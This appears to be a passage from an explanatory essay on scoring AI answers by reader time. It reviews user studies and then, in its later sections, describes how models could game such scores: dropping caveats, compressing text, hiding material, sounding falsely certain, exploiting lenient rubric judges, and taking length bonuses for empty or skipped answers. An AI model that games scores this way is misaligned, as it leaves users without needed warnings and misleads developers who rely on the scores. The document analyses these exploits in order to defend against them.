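Skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose checking the storage time for boiled eggs takes 26 seconds and each second reduces the reader's gain by 0.01 units, as in the earlier example. The check then reduces the gain by 0.26 units. If one answer in ten is wrong and a check catches half of the errors, it prevents a mistake 5% of the time. Checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose the reader more than 5.2 units, or about five times what the correct figure is worth. Someone cooking for a hospital should therefore check, even though someone deciding whether to throw away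 an egg might not.

### Trust and reading time

Time alone might reveal skipped checking if people spend less time on answers they trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found some evidence that they do. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Participants who trusted AI answers more clicked on the results more often and spent less time evaluating them.

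This is only a correlation. People who already know a subject, for instance, may both trust a correct answer and read it quickly. When Li and Aral randomly changed how the answers looked, adding reference links made people trust the answers more and spend longer on them. Highlighting the passages that the AI was less sure of made people trust the answers less and spend less time on them.

A longer visit doesn't necessarily mean that people checked the answers successfully. People who got links clicked more and stayed longer, but on average, broken or invented links increased their trust as much as valid ones did.

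Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share the answers, not whether people reached correct conclusions. They also chose the questions, and people may read differently when they care about the result. But the experiment is large and gives a good reason not to use reading time as a measure of trust. Similarly, gaze records show which words someone looked at but not whether the person was checking them.

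### Assistance that makes the work slower

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers' whole task was to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers built a fact-checking assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of its work to different groups, averaging 72 people each, and compared these groups with one that had no assistance.

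The comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, while people working alone were right on 67.3%.

Every kind of assistance increased the average time per sentence, but only search results shown with selected quotations improved accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. People who saw only the search results took the longest, and their accuracy was 68.7%, about the same as without help. The extra time was worthwhile when the assistant had picked out the relevant evidence, but not when people had to look for it themselves.

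When people saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to as much as 86% if the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than people working alone if it was wrong. These effects largely canceled out, so accuracy did not improve significantly overall. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than those without help when the assistant was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

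In a later round, after many of the workers had practiced, people without help judged 74.1% of these difficult sentences correctly. The quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Experts may therefore waste time on help that beginners would find worthwhile.

Jain and colleagues also tried paying a bonus for accuracy, which slowed people down without significantly improving their overall accuracy. This is another reason not to treat time spent as a sign of careful checking. The workers were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity, so they had little reason to hurry. Ordinary users might have ignored the long lists of search results.

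A score that subtracts time would penalize all of these forms of assistance. Someone would have to decide whether quotations were worth the extra time for six more correct judgments per 100 sentences. The paper shows the times only in a chart, but workers across all the groups averaged about 14 sentences an hour, or a little over four minutes per sentence. At that pace, a 10% increase in time would add about 43 minutes per 100 sentences, or about seven minutes for each additional correct judgment.

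### Developers who thought they were faster

When recorded time is hard to interpret, researchers can ask people whether an assistant saved them time, but a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how wrong the answers can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, they randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools.

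The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. At these rates, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it available, but the developer would believe it had taken 80. Economists and machine-learning researchers also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, by 39% and 38% respectively.

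Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, including the size of the projects and their high quality standards. The result held up in different analyses, although the researchers could not completely rule out that the experiment itself had affected it. Other developers, or the same ones on unfamiliar code, might have saved time. According to METR (2025), the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up is much more robust than the claim that AI slows developers down.

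The slowdown result is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) published estimates from a later study with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR believes the true saving could be much larger, because developers kept some work out of the study when they expected AI to speed it up. Any experiment that randomly takes away a popular tool underestimates the saving in this way, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the least likely to be included.

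Another difficulty is deciding what to time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now use AI agents to work on several tasks at once. If a developer starts three agents at the same time and each task takes an hour, the task times add up to three hours, but the developer has spent at most one. A measure of the user's time therefore has to record how long the person worked, rather than add up the task times.

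METR has also used surveys, which are inexpensive and can cover work that is hard to study in an experiment. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced. The distinction is useful because someone can work faster on things that matter less. But METR warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

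The students in Luo and colleagues' experiment also misjudged how long they had spent reading, so readers' own estimates can't replace measured time. The latency experiment showed that satisfaction ratings can't replace it either.

### Alerts when seconds count

When people have to act before a deadline, the time an assistant takes can determine whether they succeed. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) studied this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with a simulated monitoring job. Their 114 participants each watched 20 scenes with four delivery drones. In each scene, they had about 17 seconds to spot and click on three or four dangerous readings among 24 changing numbers, with help from a voice assistant.

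Before each scene, a briefing told participants about either most or only a few of the coming problems. For 56 people, the assistant then named each problem in full, in the order they occurred, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other 58, it took the briefing into account. If the listener already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant might say only "battery low" and use the saved time to describe a problem the briefing had left out.

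Both assistants spent about the same total time speaking, but people using the adaptive one caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for people using the other. The advantage came mainly from scenes where the briefing had covered only a few problems. In those scenes, people with the adaptive assistant caught 86.0%, compared with 74.5% for the other group. When the briefing had covered most of the problems, the difference was not statistically significant.

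The assistant that named everything often had no time left to mention problems that appeared late in a scene, and people using it caught 47.3% of these late problems. The adaptive assistant spoke just as much but repeated less of what people already knew, and people using it caught 89.5%.

Shorter alerts saved about half as much time as their length suggests. A short alert lasted 1.7 seconds on average and a full one 2.8. But people took longer to work out which drone a short alert referred to, so they clicked on the right reading only about half a second sooner. After short alerts, they were also slightly less likely to find the right reading at all (95.3% compared with 97.9%).

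Das and colleagues changed the choice of problems, their order and the wording at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from short wording. Their assistant also had the exact contents of the briefing. A real assistant would have to infer what its user knows, and a wrong inference could leave the user with an alert they can't interpret.

After each scene, participants marked which readings they thought had become dangerous. The adaptive assistant had helped people catch more problems, but overall it did not give them a more accurate picture of what had happened. One participant said that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up". This lack of recall may not matter to someone who only has to prevent a crash, but it would to someone who has to hand over to a colleague or learn to do the job without the assistant.

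### Which outcomes to record alongside time

Studies of assistants should record whether the user succeeded, and the best way to do so depends on the task. In the live-events experiment, satisfaction ratings mostly agreed with what people's choices were worth to them, so ratings may be good enough for matters of taste. But people in the video experiment were just as confident when the assistant had deceived them, so researchers studying factual tasks can't rely on ratings and need to compare the user's final decision with a correct answer established in advance.

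User studies also need to record how many errors people catch. The most direct way is to plant mistakes in some of the answers, as the clarifying-question experiment did, and tell participants about them at the end. If people take less time and still catch as many mistakes, the time saving is probably real. If they catch fewer, at least some of the saving probably came from skipped checking.

The test also needs correct answers, since otherwise a user who rejects everything would get a perfect score. To check for this problem, Das and colleagues counted clicks on readings that were not dangerous, and found that people with the adaptive assistant were not simply clicking more often. Planted mistakes should also be about as common and as hard to spot as an assistant's real ones, or people will be more alert in the study than at home. Matching the real error rate makes such studies expensive,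 because rare mistakes provide little data per person.

When users want to learn something, researchers should test what they remember after a delay and without the assistant. None of the experiments described here did this. The drone study came closest, but its participants answered questions immediately after each scene. Users could do better on a delayed test after reading a longer answer that explains why something is true, even if a shorter one gives the same fact sooner.

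The best answer to a question can depend on which of the three outcomes matters most. Someone unsure whether a boiled egg is still safe needs to decide correctly whether to eat it and can then forget the rule. A trainee cook needs to remember the one-week limit and the two-hour exception next month, with nobody there to ask. If an assistant wrongly said three weeks, both would need to notice the error, so the few seconds they spent doubting the answer would be more useful than the rest of the time they spent on it.

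## How a time-aware score can be gamed

If developers train a model on a time-aware score, or release whichever version scores highest, high-scoring answers become more common whether or not they help anyone. When a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage, researchers call this reward hacking.

A model could exploit three parts of a time-aware score: the time penalty, the stopping model and the gain. Researchers have observed trained models exploiting judges' mistakes about gain. Ways to exploit the other two are mostly deduced from the formulas, and nobody has yet shown how often training would produce them.

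### An answer with only the first fact

Suppose Answer C to the egg question has 20 words and gives only the one-week figure. It takes five seconds to read and never mentions the two-hour exception. The table compares it with the 60-word Answer A and the 400-word Answer B:

| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per second | 0.107 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Discounted gain, half-life of 30 s | 1.34 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
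| Gain minus 0.01 per second | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Dividing by time puts C first, even though a reader of C may eat an egg that was left on the counter overnight. Adding a fact raises an answer's average rate only if the fact adds gain faster than the rest of the answer does. C provides 0.20 units per second, while the rest of Answer A provides 0.6 units in ten seconds, or 0.06 per second. For A to tie with C, the exception would have to be worth 2.0, twice as much as the direct answer. Training on this ratio would teach a model to give the single most valuable fact and stop.

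Discounted gain ranks A above C at any half-life, because both answers reach the one-week figure at the same moment and later text can only add to this score. Subtraction also ranks A higher, unless it deducts more than 0.06 units per second. At that rate, less than 17 seconds of reading would cancel out the value of the one-week figure.

Discounting has the opposite weakness. Later text never lowers the score, so a model can only gain by adding whatever the judge might credit. With a half-life of 30 seconds, a minor nugget worth 0.1 still adds 0.025 if readers reach it after a minute. The incentive is stronger with plain rubric points, which give full credit however late a nugget appears, and in the medical training run described earlier, answers nearly tripled in length.

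### Text that looks quicker to read than it is

The easiest words to cut are those that no nugget covers. Answer A ends by saying to throw away an egg left out too long, even if it looks and smells fresh. This advice earns no points of its own, but it may stop someone from eating the egg because it smells fine. Cutting it saves 2.5 seconds and raises Answer A's gain per second from 0.107 to 0.128.

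Discounted gain stays the same in that case because the advice comes last. But a 30-word warning before the one-week figure would delay it by 7.5 seconds and lower its value by 16%. Unless the judge gives points for the warning, a model can raise its score by deleting the warning.

A model could also write "Fridge 1 wk; >2 h out, bin." At four words a second, these seven words count as less than two seconds of reading. A judge who recognizes both nuggets would score the text at 0.91 units per second, more than eight times Answer A's rate. A person would presumably need longer than that to understand it.

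An assistant can still game a score based on character count by using abbreviations, because they have few characters. A reading-time model could add time for unexpected words, but Cekini and colleagues tested theirs only on ordinary human writing. Another option is to rate clarity separately. The grading guide for *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, includes clarity, brevity and whether an answer's length suits the question. However, a model used as a judge may rate an answer as clear even if its abbreviations would slow a person down.

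An assistant can also move material to where the score doesn't count its length. For example, it could put an exception behind a link or in a section that the reader must click to open. If the judge reads the hidden text but the length count covers only the visible part, the answer gets credit for the hidden text while the score leaves out the time needed to read it.

The assistant could instead save the exception for a later message. If each answer is scored separately, Answer C still scores 0.20 units per second. But a user who then asks about eggs left out of the fridge spends another 18.5 seconds, by the earlier estimate, for a total of 1.6 units in 23.5 seconds. That is 0.068 units per second, less than Answer A provides.

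A model can reduce reading time by making the reader wait longer. HealthBench's adjustment depends on the length of the final response, so a model could spend an extra minute reasoning to cut one sentence and still score higher.

Wu et al. and Zeng et al. both trained models with a penalty on tokens and got shorter conversations. Their task scores measured results such as solved mathematics problems, so these scores don't show whether the models dropped caveats or wrote text that was harder to read.

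### Readers who leave satisfied but wrong

A reader who leaves with the right figure looks the same in message logs as one who leaves with a wrong figure. A model trained to satisfy users, as measured by these logs, could raise its score by sounding conclusive early, so that readers stop before they have doubts.

Checking the facts removes the credit for a wrong answer but can still leave an incentive to hide uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward confident guessing and penalize expressions of uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to one week being the right figure. Guessing has an expected gain of 0.6, while answering "I don't know" gains nothing.

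A score that discounts for reading time slightly penalizes honesty. An eight-word warning that the figure may be wrong takes two seconds to read. With a half-life of 30 seconds, placing it at the start of an answer lowers the value of everything after it by 4.5%. Placing it after the last nugget has no effect on discounted gain, but some readers will have left by then. If people tend to stop once they have what they came for, the readers who already believe the answer will leave first and miss the warning.

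*Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that simple changes to scoring could correct the incentive to guess. For example, a developer could subtract three units for a wrong figure. Guessing would be worthwhile only if the answer had more than a 75% chance of being right. The developer would need a reliable way to tell when an answer is wrong, and the right penalty depends on how much the mistake would harm the reader.

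### Mistakes by the judge

The best evidence of gaming in trained models concerns gain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared two training runs on the same medical questions, one judged by a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, and the other by a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that each run's judge had newly marked as met.

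With the weak judge, the model increasingly earned points for things its answers didn't contain. The share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The study sorted 53,447 cases from these runs and two similar ones on science questions in which a judge gave credit by mistake. In 36% of cases, a criterion required several things and the answer provided only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or just the right general topic. Both judges made these kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many.

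None of these runs penalized length. A length penalty would probably strengthen the incentive to write half-statements, because they are shorter. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to say that eggs left out for more than two hours should be thrown away. If a careless judge accepts "remember the two-hour rule", the model gets full credit with four words, and a reader who has never heard of the rule learns almost nothing.

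A discount also affects the order in which a model presents its points. Suppose a judge gives 0.3 units for the five-word disclaimer "Ask a doctor if unsure." With a half-life of 30 seconds, the answer's total is 1.157 if the disclaimer comes before the one-week figure and 1.151 if it comes after. The total is higher with the disclaimer first because it provides slightly more judged gain per second, even though nobody asked for it. The difference is tiny, but training can magnify it when answers are otherwise similar.

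Disclaimers became more common in the medical training run described earlier, but it is still a prediction that a discount would move them to the top of an answer.

### What an empty answer scores on HealthBench

HealthBench's length adjustment gives a bonus to answers shorter than 2,000 characters, so an answer with no characters gets the largest bonus of all. With OpenAI's published charges, the bonus is four times the charge per 500 characters:

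| Version | Bonus for an empty answer | GPT-5.5 Instant's adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.8 | 94.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 5.9 | 38.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.0 | 51.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 15.7 | 22.9 |

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the raw score as the sum of the points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the positive points available. An empty answer should meet no criteria and have a raw score of zero, so the bonus would be its whole score. A model that never said anything would then get more than two-thirds of GPT-5.5 Instant's score on HealthBench Hard, unless some of the negative criteria penalize omissions and lower its total.

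OpenAI's description of the adjustment includes no minimum length and no limit on the bonus. *InclusionMed* (2026), which used the HealthBench Professional procedure to compare models, adjusted each grade before averaging and clipped only the final mean to between 0 and 100. This clipping doesn't remove the bonus from a useless answer.

*InclusionMed* counts invalid runs as failures, and these might include blank replies. The reply "See a doctor." would presumably count as valid, and at 13 characters it would get a bonus of 15.6 on HealthBench Hard.

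An assistant that skips selected questions is a more realistic problem than one that never answers, which no developer is likely to release. GPT-5.5 Instant's raw score on HealthBench Hard was 21.3, with answers averaging 1,794 characters. Suppose half of its answers earned nothing and the other half averaged 42.6. If the model could predict which questions it would fail and left those blank, its adjusted score would rise from 22.9 to 29.9, even though none of its answers had improved.

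A nearly empty answer can earn a bonus for being short, even if it meets no criteria, because the adjustment follows the same straight line at every length. That line may fit ordinary answers well but be wrong for lengths near zero. A simple fix would be to give no bonus to an answer that meets no criteria.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* applies a similar adjustment with two safeguards. An answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero regardless of length, and no answer can score below zero. A short answer without such an error still gains from the adjustment. The adjusted scores serve only as a check on how much length matters, so there is less reason to game them than a headline score.

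OpenAI's published results show no sign of empty answers. The shortest average answer for any model in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) was 1,450 characters, or about a minute of reading.

### Shorter answers in practice

Some of the improvement in the length-adjusted scores of OpenAI's newer models comes from shorter answers. Between GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the average HealthBench answer shrank from 1,922 to 1,514 characters, which saves a reader about 17 seconds. The adjusted score rose by 3.6 points and the raw score by 1.2, so two-thirds of the improvement came from the length adjustment. On HealthBench Hard, the adjustment contributed 2.7 points of the 8.5-point gain.

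The shorter answers met slightly more of the criteria, so readers probably did benefit. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on three other sets of prompts, chosen to provoke factual mistakes. OpenAI also says in its announcement of the update that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common on financial, medical and legal prompts.

These figures are good evidence that a model can become briefer and more accurate at the same time. They are weaker evidence about whether it leaves out needed caveats, because a shorter answer has fewer statements that could be wrong, and a missing warning doesn't count as a false statement. The two models also differ in more than length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing less.

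*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows what a model omits when it is trained with a reward for factual accuracy rather than brevity. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims the model dropped were unsupported or wrong. On short questions, it also declined to answer more often when it was uncertain.

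A time penalty might not have the same effect. The accuracy reward encouraged the model to remove doubtful claims in particular, but a time penalty applies equally to false claims and true warnings.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe how they deliberately adapted a commercial medical assistant to a length penalty. The assistant passes each question through several existing models, and they gave the final writing step a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and a limit of 4,000. The average answer fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At the rate for HealthBench Professional, this reduces the penalty by 4.7 points, and it saves the reader more than a minute.

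Answers under 2,000 characters from Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system had the lowest average score, 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute this to missing key points, and they adopted the rule "Cut verbosity, never content". Their explanation is plausible, but short answers may also have been more common on questions the system handled badly. They developed the system for the company that sells the underlying platform, so an independent test of what the shorter answers left out would be useful.

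### Requiring the important points

The most direct defense is to score completeness as well as time. The nuggets in the egg example are worth 2.0 in total, so Answer C covers 50% of the value, Answer A 80% and Answer B 100%. If a benchmark compared times only among answers that covered at least 75%, it would exclude C and rank A above B.

An assistant can also game a percentage threshold by leaving out one fact and making up the points with another. At 70%, an answer could replace the two-hour exception with the freezing advice and still pass, because the direct answer and the freezing advice are together worth 1.4.

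Someone also has to decide what a complete answer contains. Sakai and colleagues propose pooling several summaries, which avoids writing a list in advance, but if all of the summaries omit the same warning, the pool will too.

A separate penalty for missing critical points solves the problem that percentages cause. In the gain-per-second score, subtracting just under half a unit for leaving out the exception is enough to put C below A. But experts have to decide which omissions matter.

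An answer can avoid every error that a benchmark penalizes and still tell a patient very little. For the clinical benchmark with the two safeguards, 14 clinicians wrote and reviewed 6,411 criteria for 1,536 questions, and 1,567 of these criteria concerned safety. The penalized errors even included leaving out some necessary calculations. On questions based on real laboratory reports, the ten models avoided 95.5% of the possible penalties on average but earned only 16% of the points for recommending what to do next.

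*Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a medical model's training, found a similar pattern on HealthBench. The original model lost points mostly by omitting things it should have included, and less often by triggering penalties. Stronger penalties for omissions could correct this, but they would also encourage a model to mention every warning an expert might have listed. The deduction for the reader's time would then have to counteract the omission penalty.

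Another defense is to give a bonus for brevity only if the answer passes a check. *HARPO* (2026) uses a similar rule to train models to write creatively without inventing facts. An answer gets points for writing quality only if a judge finds no hallucinations, or made-up claims. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the measured hallucination rate fell from 5.05% to 1.56%, and the writing score rose. Those results come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much the check contributed.

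In a time-aware score, the same structure would give no bonus to an empty answer. The check would have to cover completeness as well as truth, because Answer C contains no false statement. An all-or-nothing check also gives the model less information to learn from, because it treats an answer that misses one minor requirement the same as one that misses them all.

### Counting what happens after the answer

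Counting time over the whole conversation reduces the benefit of postponing useful material. In the egg example, it also changes the comparison between A and C even if the user asks only one question. If typing and waiting take 11 seconds, C provides 0.0625 units per second and A provides 0.0615. At 12 seconds, A scores higher. C's advantage shrinks this much because typing and waiting make up a large part of the time the user spends on either answer.

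The penalty for follow-up questions still doesn't apply when people don't know to ask one. It may even reward an assistant for discouraging questions by sounding certain. In training, a simulated user who knows every nugget will ask about missing facts that a real person has never heard of. A more realistic simulation would have to hide those facts from the simulated user and still lower the score when they never come up.

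Scoring how well users do afterward would detect that loss directly. Researchers could show people one of the answers, then ask what they would do with an egg that had been on the counter overnight. This measures whether people know what the warning was meant to tell them, and a model can't improve the result by cutting useful words that the rubric doesn't mention.

Measuring the choices people make after reading an answer is also expensive. Suppose 5% of people choose wrongly after reading answer C and 1% after reading answer A. A study would need about 280 people per answer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That might be affordable for one important question, but a benchmark with thousands of questions would need hundreds of thousands of readers. For advice about a diet or an investment, the outcome might not be known for years.

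### Hidden and varied settings

A benchmark's designers could keep its half-life or time price secret, or change it between questions. This helps when a known setting creates a sharp boundary. For example, the measure by Sakai and colleagues ignores lines beyond a certain limit, so if the limit were known, a model could put anything after it.

Randomly varying the half-life offers less protection than it seems to. Discounted gain is a weighted sum, so the average score over many random half-lives equals the score from the average discount curve. Over a long training run, a model can adapt to that curve without learning the individual half-lives. An exploit that works at every half-life, such as putting a short disclaimer first, also raises the average score.

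Keeping a score's settings secret also causes problems, because other researchers can't reproduce the score and developers can't tell whether a low score reflects slow answers or an unreasonable assumption about patience. Models may also guess how the grading works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks cases in which a model's written reasoning discusses how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

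### Testing again after training

Any check made before training can miss behavior that appears only later. In the medical run with the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer who looked only at the training score would have kept the later, worse version.

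*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning sign that takes little compute to check. The model writes answers after seeing the rubric, and the measure is how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing it. When this likelihood stops rising, training has probably stopped helping. Within each run, the measure's correlations with the scores from the three stronger judges were between 0.91 and 0.97. But it can only track progress towards what the rubric contains, so it wouldn't detect the loss of a caveat that the rubric didn't list.

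Averages can also hide damage to particular answers. One round of *Cura 1T*'s training raised the score on HealthBench Professional from 50.3 to 60.1 and on HealthBench Hard from 22.2 to 33.2. But in the conversations where the model got worse, scores fell by 25.2 points on Professional and 50.8 on Hard. The developers discarded that round and cleaned up the training examples, and the next version scored 63.4 on Professional and 37.2 on Hard.

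Trials with people can catch problems that the rubric and the model judge miss, as long as the questions and readers are new. If a developer runs the same trial after every change and always keeps the version that scores best, the trial gradually becomes part of the training. New trials take time and money, so a developer might run them only before a release and rely on cheaper checks during training.

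### Leaving time out is also a choice

One objection to a time-aware score is that any fixed score stops working when a model is trained hard enough to maximize it. The medical training runs support this objection, because the overall quality of the answers fell even with the stronger judge. A formula for the reader's time adds more assumptions that a model can exploit.

However, models can also game a score that ignores the reader's time, by padding their answers. There is much better evidence of answers getting longer under rubric training than of any of the tricks with time described here. A developer who rejects time-aware scores because models might game them still has to deal with padding.

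A stronger reason to avoid training on gain per second alone is that a score that encourages omissions may do harm its users never report. Readers can see when an answer is too long, and they can skip ahead or complain, but they usually can't see that a warning is missing.

But readers can also miss a warning in a long answer. With a half-life of 30 seconds, about 75% of Answer A's readers reach the two-hour exception, compared with 18% of Answer B's and none of Answer C's. By this estimate, putting the warning at word 300 is almost as bad as leaving it out. With a half-life of 224 seconds, 79% of B's readers reach it, so leaving it out is far worse.

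Even a very small penalty for time may not be a safe compromise. Zeng and colleagues used a tiny one, and it still substantially reduced the text their model showed users, so developers need to look at what the model removed as well as the size of the penalty per second.
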